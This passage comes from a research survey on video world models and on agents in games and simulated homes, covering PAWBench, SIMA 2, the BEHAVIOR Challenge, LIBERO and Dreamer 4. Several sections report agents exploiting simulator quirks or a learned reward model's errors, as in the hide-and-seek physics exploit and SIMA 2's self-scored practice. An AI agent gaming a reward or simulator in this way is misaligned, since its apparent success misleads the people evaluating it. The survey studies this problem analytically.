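Longer prompts help on Physics-IQ Verified as well. In *World Models Need a Physical Registry*, the same fine-tuned model scored 36.0 with ordinary prompts and 43.6 with expanded ones. Nearly all of the larger gains were in parts of the score that don't depend closely on timing. The score for where movement happens rose by 14 points, while the score for where and when it happens rose by less than 3.

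A careful test can close this loophole. *Do Video Generators Track the World Across Segments?* (2026) presents 200 cases in which something changes in one clip and the next clip should reveal the result. For example, if a woman puts a key in a drawer and shuts it, the next prompt might ask for a clip of her opening the drawer, without mentioning the key. The researchers threw out or remade any case in which the prompt or the last frame revealed the answer.

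### Getting the odds right

All these tests score one video at a time, but many physical events can end in several ways. A simulator has to produce each ending about as often as it really happens. If a simulated coin nearly always lands heads, an agent that practises with it will learn to bet on heads.

Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *PAWBench*, tested this directly. They gave eleven generators the same picture and the same prompt 50 times over and recorded how each video ended. For 25 of their 50 scenes, such as tossing a coin or spinning a wheel, they could work out the true odds in advance. They compare these with the generator's results by the total variation distance:

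$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|\hat p(y) - q(y)\right|$$

Here $q(y)$ is the true probability of outcome $y$, and $\hat p(y)$ is the share of readable videos that end in $y$. The distance is the share of those videos that would have to end differently for $\hat p$ to match $q$.

Suppose a generator makes 20 videos of a fair coin toss and 18 of them land heads. The distance is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(|0.9-0.5| + |0.1-0.5|\right) = 0.4$$

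or 40 on PAWBench's scale, which multiplies by 100. Eight of the 20 videos would have to change from heads to tails. Every one of them may look perfect, and a rater who saw any single video would have no reason to complain. But a fair coin gives a split of 18 to 2 or worse, in either direction, only about once in 2,500 sets of 20 tosses.

Even a perfect simulator would usually score above zero, because a fair coin rarely gives exactly 25 heads in 50 tosses. Pu and colleagues therefore simulated draws from the true odds, making as many draws as each generator had produced readable videos. The simulated draws had an average distance of 8.3, compared with 31.2 for the generators. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Super did best, at 20.5, and Alibaba's HappyHorse did worst, at 43.1.

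An AI judge labeled the outcomes and agreed with people on 81.3% of the videos where both gave a clear answer. Wrong labels can change the distance by no more than the share of videos labeled wrongly. If the agreement rate were the same across all the scenes, and every mistake made the generators look worse, the average distance by human labels would still be about 12.5, which is more than chance would explain. For Cosmos 3 Super alone, though, the judge's mistakes could in the worst case account for the whole distance.

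In the other 25 scenes, such as flipping a bottle, nobody can calculate the odds, so the team only counted how many of the possible endings each generator produced. The generators' averages ranged from 42% to 72%. Making 100 videos instead of 50 produced more endings for three of the four generators tested, but hardly changed how far the results were from the true odds.

Correct odds alone wouldn't show a grasp of cause, because a generator that ignored the coin and picked an ending at random would pass the coin test. So Pu and colleagues also made paired changes to the scenes. Some changes should alter the odds, such as tilting an upright pencil, while others shouldn't, such as putting a sign that hints at an outcome next to a board of pegs with balls bouncing down through it. The generators often responded too little to the tilt, or in the wrong direction. Wan 2.2, for example, made a pencil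 that was already leaning left fall left in only about 59% of videos. Several generators also shifted their results to match the sign.

The team then tried to fix this failure with further training. They trained five copies of Wan 2.2 on clips of falling pencils, with a different share falling left in each copy's clips.

| Share of training clips that fall left | Distance, upright pencil | Distance, left-leaning pencil |
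|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.3 | 41.3 |
| 0% | 50.0 | 97.2 |
| 20% | 17.6 | 50.0 |
| 50% | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| 80% | 48.0 | 0.0 |
| 100% | 50.0 | 0.0 |

No version got both scenes right. When pencils fell left in 80% of the training clips, the leaning pencil always fell in the correct direction, but the upright one also fell left almost every time. Training changed how often pencils fell left overall, but didn't teach the model that the direction depends on the tilt. Kang and colleagues saw something similar with their slow balls, but this model was a large generator trained on real video. The experiment was very small, with one object and one model, and the training wasn't designed to teach the link between tilt and direction.

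Web video could easily cause errors of this kind. People post the bottle flip that lands upright and leave out the forty failed attempts. A generator that reproduced its training footage perfectly would therefore overestimate the odds of a bottle landing upright, and more footage of the same sort wouldn't correct the error.

Getting the odds wrong may not be a sign of poor understanding, because language models do it too. Pu and colleagues showed the scenes to five models that handle both images and text and asked each repeatedly what would happen. The models' distances ranged from 34.8 to 42.3, worse than the average video generator's. Earlier research had found that language models often describe a set of odds better than they reproduce it. A person asked to invent 50 coin tosses wouldn't do it perfectly either. So a high distance shows that a generator simulates chance poorly, but not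 that it has learned little about coins. Its failure to respond to a tilted pencil is better evidence about its grasp of cause.

Instructions can bring the mix of endings closer to the correct one, but only if someone already knows the correct proportions. When the team told four generators which ending to produce in each video, and requested the endings in the right proportions, the distances fell to between 10.8 and 18.0. The generators still produced the requested ending in only 38% to 58% of videos.

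### Successive models on the same test

To see a trend, we need to compare an older and a newer model on the same test, because a single round of scores can't show one. There are a few such pairs.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's own test, motion quality in physics scenes | Seedance 1.5 Pro: below 2.4 | Seedance 2.0: 2.87 to 3.33 |
| PhyGround, overall (1 to 5) | LTX-2: 2.56 | LTX-2.3: 2.69 |
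| WorldReasonBench (0 to 100) | Wan 2.2: 17.5 | Wan 2.6: 32.4 |
| VGI-Bench (0 to 100) | Wan 2.2: 21.6 | Wan 2.7: 35.7 |
| PAWBench, distance from true odds (lower is better) | Wan 2.2: 26.3 | Wan 2.7: 26.3 |
| PAWBench, distance from true odds (lower is better) | LTX-2.3: 30.1 | LTX-2.5: 30.2 |
| PAWBench, share of possible endings shown | Wan 2.2: 63.4% | Wan 2.7: 50.0% |
| PAWBench, share of possible endings shown | LTX-2.3: 71.7% | LTX-2.5: 57.4% |

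The first row deserves less weight than the rest because it comes from *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's report on its own model. Newer models do better in every row where videos are scored individually, and the Wan models improved a great deal. On the distribution test, however, the newer models are no closer to the true odds and show fewer of the possible endings.

The PAWBench averages leave out scenes in which too few videos had a readable ending, so the comparison of odds is rough. Of the 25 scenes with known odds, Wan 2.2 had enough readable endings in 16 and Wan 2.7 in 23. That is real progress, but it means the two averages cover different scenes. The fall in the share of endings is harder to dismiss for Wan, because the older model had enough readable endings in 23 of the scenes used for that measure and the newer one in 24. The share may have fallen because developers tune newer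 generators to produce clips that people like, which could lead a generator to repeat one attractive way for a bottle to land. If so, tuning that improves individual videos could also make a set of them less representative of what happens in the world.

Comparing models of different sizes from the same family shows the effect of scale slightly more clearly. On PhyGround, Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2.5 scored 2.58 with 2 billion parameters and 2.91 with 14 billion. The gain came mainly from solid objects and liquids, while the score for light and shadow stayed almost the same. If each sevenfold increase in size kept adding a third of a point, a score of 4 would require a model about 600 times larger than the 14-billion-parameter one. Two models are too few to establish a rate, and better data would also help, but the estimate suggests that increasing size alone would be an inefficient way to reach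 that score.

### Failures that shrink, or a fixed limit

There is strong evidence that failures shrink wherever the training data can cover the problem. Kang and colleagues' largest model made far fewer mistakes with new combinations after it had seen more combinations. Wan's scores on tasks and reasoning rose by more than half within a few versions, so Wan 2.2's results already seem to be poor evidence of what video generators can't do.

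The case for a fixed limit rests on three failures that scale didn't fix: the balls outside the training range, the odds on PAWBench and the pencils. But Kang and colleagues' models were small by current standards, the PAWBench averages cover different scenes, and the pencil experiment changed only the mix of training clips. None of these results shows that a much larger model trained on varied footage would fail in the same way. They do show that a model can score well on single videos and still have a poor grasp of what depends on what. A forecast that generators will soon simulate unfamiliar situations therefore needs separate evidence, and so far there is very little.

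Research by He and colleagues gives one reason the limit might lie in the method. They followed generators through the rounds of noise removal and found that the early rounds determine the solution and the later ones mostly refine it, even when it is wrong. If the early rounds put a maze path through a wall, the later ones usually just sharpen that path. If this is the main obstacle, training on more footage won't remove it, but a system that checks its own frames and starts again might.

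A test that could decide between the two readings would use a physical rule the generator can't have copied. Suppose the opening frames show a ball that takes 0.71 seconds to fall one metre, which implies gravity less than half as strong as Earth's, while a clock ticks at its usual rate in the background to rule out slow motion. A second ball then drops from two metres. It should land after 1.0 seconds, but a generator that falls back on familiar footage will show it landing after about 0.64. Researchers would run this test on a family of models that differ only in size, with a prompt that doesn't mention speed or gravity. If the landing time moves steadily towards 1.0 as the models grow, the failures are shrinking. If it stays near 0.64 while the pictures keep getting better, the models aren't learning the rule as they grow.

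The pencils would make a good companion test of cause. If a model has learned how the fall depends on the lean, its videos should show an upright pencil falling left about half the time and a left-leaning pencil falling left nearly every time. This shift should be sharper in larger models. *BoxWorld* (2026) has a useful scoring rule for pairs of videos that start from the same scene but contain different actions. A generator passes only if both videos turn out right, so one that shows a door opening for everyone gets no credit for opening it to the person with the key card. Adding some real footage to the videos that people rate would also show how high a score is possible in practice.

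These tests don't currently work for joint-embedding models, which produce no video to grade. If a version of the tests measured the landing time from the models' predictions instead, critics of pixel prediction could try to show that their own method does better.

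## How far agents in virtual worlds have come

An agent's work is easier to grade than a video, because the grader only has to check whether a campfire, for example, is burning when time runs out, not whether the flames look right. The evidence is therefore fairly clear about what agents have done in virtual worlds. It is much less clear about how they would do on tasks they never practised, which is the evidence needed to forecast progress on harder tasks.

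### Early agents and their limits

By 2015, DeepMind had trained an agent called DQN to play dozens of Atari games using only the screen and the score. In Breakout, it learned to tunnel through the wall of bricks, a strategy its developers hadn't thought of. But PBS reported that it failed at games that needed planning, such as Ms. Pac-Man. It also had to learn each new game from scratch. In 2017, researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle in Breakout slightly upwards, and a similar agent that had mastered the game could no longer play it well.

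The same year, DeepMind trained simulated bodies to run, jump and scramble over obstacles by rewarding them for little more than moving forward. Their movements were awkward but effective. Each policy worked for only one body and could only move it forward.

OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment produced more varied behaviour from an equally simple reward. Two teams of agents played against each other in a room with boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. Eventually the seekers exploited a quirk in the physics to ride on top of the boxes. Each team's progress made the other team's task harder, so nobody had to write a series of increasingly hard lessons. But this took hundreds of millions of rounds, and the agents received the positions of nearby objects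 as numbers, so they didn't have to recognize objects in images.

DeepMind built XLand, a program that generated hundreds of thousands of worlds and games, to train agents that could play more than a single game. In 2021 an agent trained there could play many XLand games it had not seen before. In 2023 its successor, the adaptive agent, could work out the hidden rules of a new game in a few tries, about as quickly as people did. Both agents worked in worlds made of the same blocks, ramps and coloured shapes, and their goals were written in a small fixed code, so people could not give them requests in ordinary language, such as "fetch some wood".

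*SIMA 2* recounts that most early agents learned everything from scratch, so they largely failed outside the settings they had trained in. An agent trained on a single game, for example, could learn what a door is only from that game. Developers now start from a model that has already learned about doors from text and images.

### SIMA 2 in familiar games

Google DeepMind's SIMA 1, from 2024, could follow hundreds of short instructions, such as "Go to the campfire", in a range of 3D games. It learned language only from the labels on its gameplay recordings and couldn't produce text, so it couldn't reason in words. DeepMind announced *SIMA 2*, which is built around a small, fast Gemini model, on 13 November 2025.

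SIMA 2's developers had people work in pairs to record some of the human play that the agent learned to imitate. A "setter" watched the screen and gave instructions while a "solver" played. This guaranteed that the instruction came before the action, whereas a player who labels a recording afterwards may describe a goal they didn't have at the time.

Recordings of play contain no reasoning, so the SIMA Team used a larger Gemini model to add thoughts and dialogue to a fairly small number of good recordings. The added text fitted what the player could see at each moment. The team also trained the agent on ordinary Gemini training data to keep it from losing its existing abilities.

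SIMA 2 understands much more than SIMA 1. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it identifies the red one. It also follows instructions in French or Mandarin, although its gameplay data contained only English instructions.

In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeds about twice as often as SIMA 1 and comes close to experienced human players working under the same time limits. It nearly matches them at handling objects and interacting with machines and characters, but does worse at gathering resources and at combat. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly, then chase the deer if it bolts. People also do much better at combat without time limits, so speed seems to be part of the difficulty.

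The developers tested whether all this training was necessary by giving similar tasks to ordinary Gemini models. Even after much work on the prompts, the small model that SIMA 2 starts from succeeded 3.2% of the time, and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%. The SIMA Team concludes that models don't learn to act competently from training on language and images, and need separate training for it. That was reasonable in 2025, but results from simulated kitchens a year later complicate it.

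The extra training also cost the model some of its other abilities. The changes below are relative to the original Gemini model's score.

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning too |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

*SIMA 2* describes the regression as minor, which seems generous given that the model lost about a sixth of its mathematics score and a fifth of its science score. The model is still much better than some earlier agents, which lost the ability to converse at all.

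One way to avoid the loss is to leave a stronger model unchanged and use it to direct the agent. The SIMA Team tried this with Gemini Pro, which periodically processed the recent video, gave SIMA 2 its next instruction, and wrote a summary that it received as input the next time. The combined system built a campfire by following a diagram. The team presents this and a few similar cases as demonstrations and doesn't report success rates.

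### Games it had not trained on

The SIMA Team tested its agents on 50 kinds of Minecraft task, each with 15 different starting worlds. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 kinds, and SIMA 1 completed tasks of two: digging up dirt and fighting a spider.

The figure of 26 out of 50 is easy to mistake for a success rate of about half. If one success in 15 attempts was enough for a category to count, an agent with only a 5% chance on every attempt would be expected to complete

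$$50\times\left(1-0.95^{15}\right)\approx 27$$

categories. SIMA 2's true average must be higher than that, because it beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in both Minecraft and ASKA, the Viking survival game. So its success rate in Minecraft lies somewhere between about 10% and 52%.

To see how hard the tasks were, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, these players succeeded at roughly 19% of 16 sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of 25 sampled ASKA tasks. The researchers suggest that SIMA 2's initial performance in a new game is approaching that of a person playing it for the first time.

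They also warn against reading too much into the comparison. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, whereas the agent tended to fail because it explored badly. The people also stopped being beginners within two or three tasks, once they had learned how the game worked. And SIMA 2 wasn't a true beginner at Minecraft, because Gemini already knew about the game.

The human samples also look small. The two percentages match 3 successes out of 16 and 8 out of 25, which suggests each task may have had just one attempt. If so, beginners' true success rate could plausibly be from 7% to 43% in Minecraft and from 17% to 52% in ASKA. Because these ranges are so wide, an agent could "approach" beginners' measured performance without being very good.

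Even so, SIMA 2 improved on SIMA 1, which was given the same tests. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little beyond opening the map or picking up something at its feet. SIMA 2 could find a campfire that looked unlike any in its training and read the buttons in an unfamiliar menu. With a person giving instructions, it also got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game. The game's main tool is a suction device, which had no equivalent in SIMA 2's training.

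### Learning from its own practice

SIMA 2 can keep learning in a new game without more human recordings. A Gemini model, the task setter, uses the current state of the game to propose something that the agent could probably do from there. SIMA 2 attempts it. Another Gemini model, the reward model, scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The developers then train SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeat the process. The task setter can use the scores to set more practice in skills that score badly.

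The team first ran this loop in ASKA on a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it did so on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

That last comparison is somewhat doubtful because the agent was trained to raise the same score, which a Gemini model awarded. Such a model may make consistent errors, and an agent trained on its scores will tend to exploit them. Under the scoring guide, players also lose points for unnecessary actions, which people often take when they are enjoying a game. The developers adjusted the guide to match human preferences, but only on a small set of videos.

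A second experiment in ASKA is better evidence because the game records the agent's progress. This time the task setter chose the practice tasks. After the agent had practised, a person told it which steps to take through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. It had also learned to use the crafting menu, which it couldn't do at first. Because a person chose the steps, the experiment showed that the agent had learned the skills but not that it could plan a whole game.

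The team ran the same loop in cities generated by Genie 3 and tested the agent in generated countryside. Its scores improved on most of the tasks there too. The tasks mainly involved finding the way to something, such as a red mushroom, and a Gemini model again scored them.

### After SIMA 2

In early November 2026, Google DeepMind's website still featured SIMA 2 among its latest breakthroughs, with no sign of a SIMA 3, but the company has continued to work on games. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, describe partnerships with developers to prototype new kinds of play. According to Boursorama's *Google DeepMind investit dans un studio de jeux vidéo*, the company has also bought a minority stake in the studio behind EVE Online, a game in which thousands of players trade and fight across a virtual galaxy. The research will start in offline copies of the game and focus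 on long-term planning, memory and continual learning. The SIMA Team acknowledges related weaknesses in SIMA 2, which struggles with very long tasks and remembers only a short stretch of recent play.

*NitroGen* (January 2026) trained an agent on 40,000 hours of public gameplay video from more than 1,000 games, using software that infers the player's button presses from the video. This gave it far more variety than the ten environments SIMA 2 trained on, and nobody had to be hired to play. On games outside its training, NitroGen improved task success by up to 52% over models trained from scratch. That gain is relative, so at best it would raise a success rate of 20% to about 30%. The comparison also measures how much broad experience helps an agent learn a new game, which is different from being able to play the game without practice.

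### Household chores in simulation

To pick up an axe, a game agent only has to press a key, but a simulated robot has to close its gripper around the handle, so it can fail in many more ways. Stanford's BEHAVIOR Challenge tests simulated robots on complete household chores, which range from making toast to tidying a room, according to Myers's Stanford article about the first contest. The *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* has 100 chores in seven simulated homes.

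The robot has two arms and must drive from room to room. It receives colour and depth images from its cameras and the positions of its own joints, but not the simulator's list of where everything is. The organizers supply 200 human demonstrations of each chore, which average about six minutes. The tests use the same chores with new starting arrangements.

Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by Q-score, the share of a chore's sub-goals that the robot achieves. Suppose the goal is to have four cups in a cupboard with the door shut. A robot that puts away three cups and leaves the door open achieves three of the five sub-goals and scores 0.6. The full success rate counts only chores in which the robot achieves every sub-goal.

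In *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) give the official results from the organizers' private tests alongside the previous year's. Their team, IF1001, came second in 2026.

| Entry | Type of system | Q-score | Chores fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | Vision-language-action model | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2025, second | Vision-language-action model | 0.251 | 11.4% |
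| 2026, first (The North Star) | Hierarchical, with self-improvement | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2026, second (IF1001) | World action model | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026, third (Cyber) | World action model | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 2026, sixth (XYRobot) | Vision-language-action model, with self-improvement | 0.484 | 28.9% |

The rules changed between the two contests. The first had 50 chores and allowed robots twice as long as the average human demonstration, while the second had 100 and allowed only one and a half times as long. The 50 new chores also seem to be slightly easier. A closer comparison uses only the original 50 chores, on the public versions of the tests, where the 2025 winner completed 11.2% and IF1001 completed 38.1%. Performance on the same chores therefore more than tripled in a year, and this probably understates the gain because IF1001 had less time.

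To illustrate what that jump could mean, suppose every chore has ten stages, each of which succeeds or fails independently. Going from 11.2% to 38.1% of chores completed would then mean that the robots had roughly halved their failure rate per stage, from about 20% to about 9%. To complete 90% of chores, they would have to cut that rate to about 1%, a further ninefold reduction.

Robots did little better in contests before BEHAVIOR. In 2023, 61 teams entered one in which a simulated robot had to find a named object in an unfamiliar home and move it somewhere else. The winner succeeded 10.8% of the time, according to *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (2024). The tests are too different to show a trend, but moving one object was about as hard for the best system in 2023 as completing a whole BEHAVIOR chore was for the best system in 2025.

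### What produced the gains of 2026

Two of the top three entries were world action models, policies built on video generators. This seems to support the view that progress in video will bring progress in agents. IF1001 started from Nvidia's Cosmos 3, which generates future video and actions together. The team's basic version, trained on demonstrations of all 100 chores, scored only 0.434 and completed 21.3% of them. Robot Learning Collective, the independent team that won in 2025, reports in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) that its updated vision-language-action model scored 0.392 by itself. The gap of 0.04 is weak evidence about which kind of model is better, because the two teams had different training budgets.

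In controlled experiments with a model called Fast-WAM, which He and colleagues also cite, removing video prediction from training hurt the policy more than skipping video generation while it acted. If this holds more widely, robots benefit from having learned to predict video but may not need to generate any as they act.

Most of IF1001's advantage came from additions designed around the 100 chores. The team trained 17 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialize the model. Each adapter covers a group of five or six chores. Seventeen chores begin in one kitchen, and the team wanted to stop the policy from confusing them, so no group contains two chores that begin in the same room of the same home. The adapters raised the score to 0.494. The team then selected the best settings for each chore and added more adapters for picking up, placing, opening and closing, which raised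 the score to 0.581. Further changes brought the final system to 0.613.

These methods fit the rules and don't seem to have overfitted the public tests, since the private score was almost identical. But they limit what we can infer from the score about new tasks. The model receives the chore's number as an input and has learned a separate code for each of the 100 chores, so it would have no code for a new one. The robot also follows a fairly fixed routine. In one version, a network used recent images to estimate for the policy how much of the chore was done. When the researchers replaced this estimate with a plain clock, the score fell only from 0.494 to 0.480.

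Much of what these agents still lack is reliability. He and colleagues' finished system had a success rate of 40.9%. When they picked the best result for each test from all their past runs, a measure similar to pass@k, the rate was 79.5%. Some version of the system had therefore passed about four in five of the tests at least once, but could not be relied on to pass them again.

Averages also hide large differences between chores. The policy in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* scored at least 0.75 on 13 chores and zero on eight. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from another team, reports that the robot cooked a brisket in seven of ten runs but failed every time to clean a patio. Partial credit can also mislead. Spraying fruit trees and tidying a bathroom both had a Q-score of 0.700, but the robot finished the spraying in seven of ten runs and the tidying in only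 two.

Even teams that kept to the same approach improved quickly between contests. *Openpi Comet* (2025), the 2025 runner-up's report on that contest, gives a score of 0.345 on public tests, well above the team's official 0.251. Robot Learning Collective raised its score on the original 50 chores from 0.260 to 0.371, using one set of weights instead of its previous four. The team credits longer training, demonstrations from the 50 extra chores, improvements to the model and bug fixes. Knowing how much the extra chores contributed would show whether learning one chore helps with another.

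### General models as robot operators

In 2025, Gemini models without special training could hardly act in a game. In 2026, several teams had general models operate BEHAVIOR's robot while other software handled the detailed movement. Robot Learning Collective tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 14 chores, chosen because the team's own policy did badly on them. Astra looked at the camera images and chose where things should go, while a conventional controller moved the robot and reported back when it got stuck. Together they scored 0.639, against 0.108 for the policy. The choice of chores exaggerates the difference, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

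A team from SenseNova ran Astra on all 100 chores and reported a 37% success rate within the contest's step limit. With one run per chore, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so Astra is roughly level with the specialist systems near the top of the table. Preparation and execution together took an average of over 70 million tokens and over 400 minutes per chore, compared with about six minutes for a person steering the robot.

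These results weaken but don't quite overturn the SIMA Team's conclusion that a general model needs its own training in how to act, because a game agent that chooses every key press does work that Astra leaves to the controller. The chores also weren't new to the system. SenseNova's version used knowledge that the team had prepared from the human demonstrations. *RoboHarness* (2026) gave a different general model tools for controlling the robot, and a person wrote a prompt for each chore that included a procedure for doing it. Following written steps in a new kitchen is useful, but the model didn't have to work out those steps itself. That system averaged 0.445 on ten of the 2025 chores, according to He and colleagues.

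### When a familiar test changes slightly

LIBERO, a simpler test from 2023, shows how misleading high scores on familiar tasks can be. A single simulated arm handles objects on or near a table, in short tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Researchers usually report results on four sets of ten tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each task. By 2025, the best vision-language-action models succeeded more than 95% of the time, so their scores barely differed.

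Two groups then tested models on altered versions of LIBERO. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied the camera angle, the lighting, the background, the layout of objects, the arm's starting position and the wording of the instructions. Moderate changes cut success rates from 95% to below 30%, and changes to the camera angle and the arm's starting position lowered them most. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and found that scores above 90% could fall to zero.

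Rephrasing an instruction made little difference, but the models also carried on much as before when the instruction was nonsense. *LIBERO-PRO* replaced the target with another object, and the models kept making the same grasping movements. They had apparently learned which movements go with which scene. That is enough in the standard test because the scene nearly always reveals the task.

Both studies tested models from 2025, and training on more varied scenes should help with camera angles and lighting. BEHAVIOR is also harder to pass by memory, because objects start in different places and the robot has to travel between rooms. Still, IF1001's developers carefully separated chores that start in the same kitchen, which suggests they were worried about the same weakness. They cite poor instruction-following as one reason they chose a world action model.

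### Telling new tasks from familiar ones

A contest could test this with existing material. BEHAVIOR's designers have defined 1,000 household activities, of which the 2026 contest used 100. The organizers could keep ten others secret and describe each to the robot in a sentence, without demonstrations or a written procedure. They could then release the usual 200 demonstrations, let the same teams train on them, and run the ten chores again. The first score divided by the second would show how much a robot's ability depends on having seen the chore done. The ratio should rise from year to year if agents are learning to do housework in general, and stay low if they are learning a longer list of chores.

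The kitchen where 17 chores begin would make a good test of whether robots follow instructions. An experimenter could leave the scene unchanged and give the robot the instruction for a different one of the 17. A robot that understands the instruction will start that chore, while one that has memorized the kitchen will do the usual one. A nonsense instruction would reveal memorization just as well, because the robot would still do the usual chore.

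Practice makes the distinction less sharp, because people practise too. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), agents explore a chore over 128 practice runs. They get a description of the chore and pictures of someone completing it, but no record of the movements. The researchers then freeze what the agents have produced and test it on other arrangements of the same chore. They chose six long chores on which the 2025 winner had averaged a Q-score of 8.2%. Success would show that an agent can learn a new skill, as SIMA 2 did in ASKA, but not that it already had the skill. Reports of these scores should therefore state how much the agent practised.

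Games offer a cleaner test, since a game released after an agent's training ends can't be in its training data. An agent and a group of newcomers could play such a game for an hour, with no training between tasks, while researchers record their success on each task in order. If the agent does as well as the newcomers on the first task but is far behind by the tenth, it started with plenty of general knowledge and learned very little from playing. The SIMA Team's human players stopped being beginners within two or three tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, works on a similar principle.

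## Can video models supply the worlds in which agents learn?

Unfamiliar worlds are useful for training agents as well as testing them, and advocates of scaling hope that video models will supply such worlds. SIMA 2 improved by practising in Genie 3's worlds, but its developers tested it only in other generated scenes, so the experiment doesn't show whether its skills would transfer to worlds that Genie 3 didn't generate.

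Agents can practise inside a video model, developers can test a finished policy in one, and a robot can use one as its controller. Practice is the most demanding use, because the model has to stay accurate while the agent searches for any behaviour that earns a reward. A controller needs accurate predictions for only a second or two, and a test only has to rank policies correctly.

### Practice in an imagined Minecraft

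*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. To get a diamond, a player must first make tools from wood, then stone, then iron. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the previous version, which found diamonds by playing the game for up to 100 million steps. A half-trained robot can't safely practise that much, so Dreamer 4's developers gave it only a fixed 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' key presses and mouse movements.

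Dreamer 4 first learns to predict the game. One network compresses each frame into a code, and another, with 1.6 billion parameters, predicts the next code from earlier frames and the player's actions. The model needs only four rounds of noise removal per frame, so it runs at 21 frames per second on one chip. The developers trained it to predict the clean code $x_1$ directly because small errors built up over long sequences when it predicted the direction $x_1 - x_0$, as in ordinary flow matching. The model also adds a little noise to frames it has already generated, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in them.

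Next, the same network learns to act. The developers give it the task the player was working on, one of 20, and it learns to predict the player's actions and whether those actions will earn a reward.

The agent then practises in its imagination. Starting from a moment in the recordings, the policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next frame, the reward predictor scores it, and the cycle repeats. A further small network estimates $v_t$, the total reward still to come. While an episode continues, training compares that estimate with

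$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the calculation relies on later imagined events rather than on the estimate. The factor $\gamma = 0.997$ makes distant rewards count for less. At 20 actions a second, a reward loses half its weight for every 12 seconds of delay. If $R_t$ is higher than $v_t$, the action turned out better than expected, and training makes it more likely. Because $v_t$ covers rewards beyond the end of the imagined sequence, the agent can learn parts of a long task from short sequences.

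Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in the real game for 1,000 hour-long episodes, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory.

| Agent | Training data | Success in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's VPT | 270,000 hours of YouTube play, with inferred actions | Sticks in 53% of episodes |
| Policy built on Gemma 3, a vision-language model | The 2,541 hours of recordings | Iron pickaxe in 11% |
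| Dreamer 4 | The 2,541 hours of recordings | Stone pickaxe in over 90%, iron pickaxe in 29%, diamond in 0.7% |

The agent obtained diamonds in about seven of every 1,000 episodes. Even when it had made an iron pickaxe, it went on to obtain a diamond in only about one in 40 episodes. It also followed a fixed list of prompts specifying which item to pursue next, so it didn't have to plan the sequence itself.

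Practicing inside its world model made Dreamer 4 faster and more successful, and helped most with the hardest items. The recordings were the same before and after, so the improvement must have come from this practice. A policy that only imitated people also did better when it started from the world model than when it started from Gemma 3, even though Gemma 3 had much more pretraining. This supports the claim that predicting video teaches something useful for acting.

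Dreamer 4 also needed few recordings of actions. The researchers trained one version on all the video but gave it the actions for only 100 hours. On two measures of how accurately the generated frames followed the player's actions, it got 85% and 100% of the benefit of having every action. When they withheld all actions from two regions of the game that look quite different from the rest, the model still got 76% and 80% of the benefit there. It needed ordinary video of those regions, and a version trained without that video generated them poorly. If robots are similar, most of their training video could come without motor commands.

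Minecraft is a favourable case because every world follows the same rules, and the developers had thousands of hours of recordings of that exact game. They also didn't start from a general video generator. Dreamer 4 shows that an agent can learn a long task inside a learned simulator, but not that agents could learn tasks in worlds that a system like Genie generates from a sentence.

### When agents exploit the simulator

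Training makes an agent repeat whatever scores well, including actions that score well only because the simulator is wrong. Hand-built simulators have this problem too. For example, OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents exploited a quirk in their simulator's physics.

Even rare errors can mislead an agent that tries enough things. Suppose it tries 500 useless strategies, and the simulator has a 1% chance of wrongly showing each one succeed. The chance that at least one appears to work is

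$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

If an agent finds a strategy that succeeds only because of an error in the simulator, training will favour that strategy. A simulator can therefore be right about 99% of ordinary behaviour and still be wrong about the behaviour that training selects.

Generated robot videos contain many errors that an agent could exploit. Deng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World*, tested 25 video generators on RBench, a set of 650 pictures and prompts that covers arms, humanoids and four-legged robots. They describe failures in which robot parts float or pass through solid objects, things appear or vanish without cause, and objects move with a gripper that isn't touching them. Some robots approach an object but never grasp it, or only touch a surface they were supposed to wipe. AI models do part of the grading, and RBench's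 ranking of the generators correlates at 0.96 with people's judgments.

An agent would learn bad habits from these errors. If a cup follows the gripper without contact, the agent has no reason to learn to close its fingers. If obstacles sometimes vanish, it may learn to drive straight at them.

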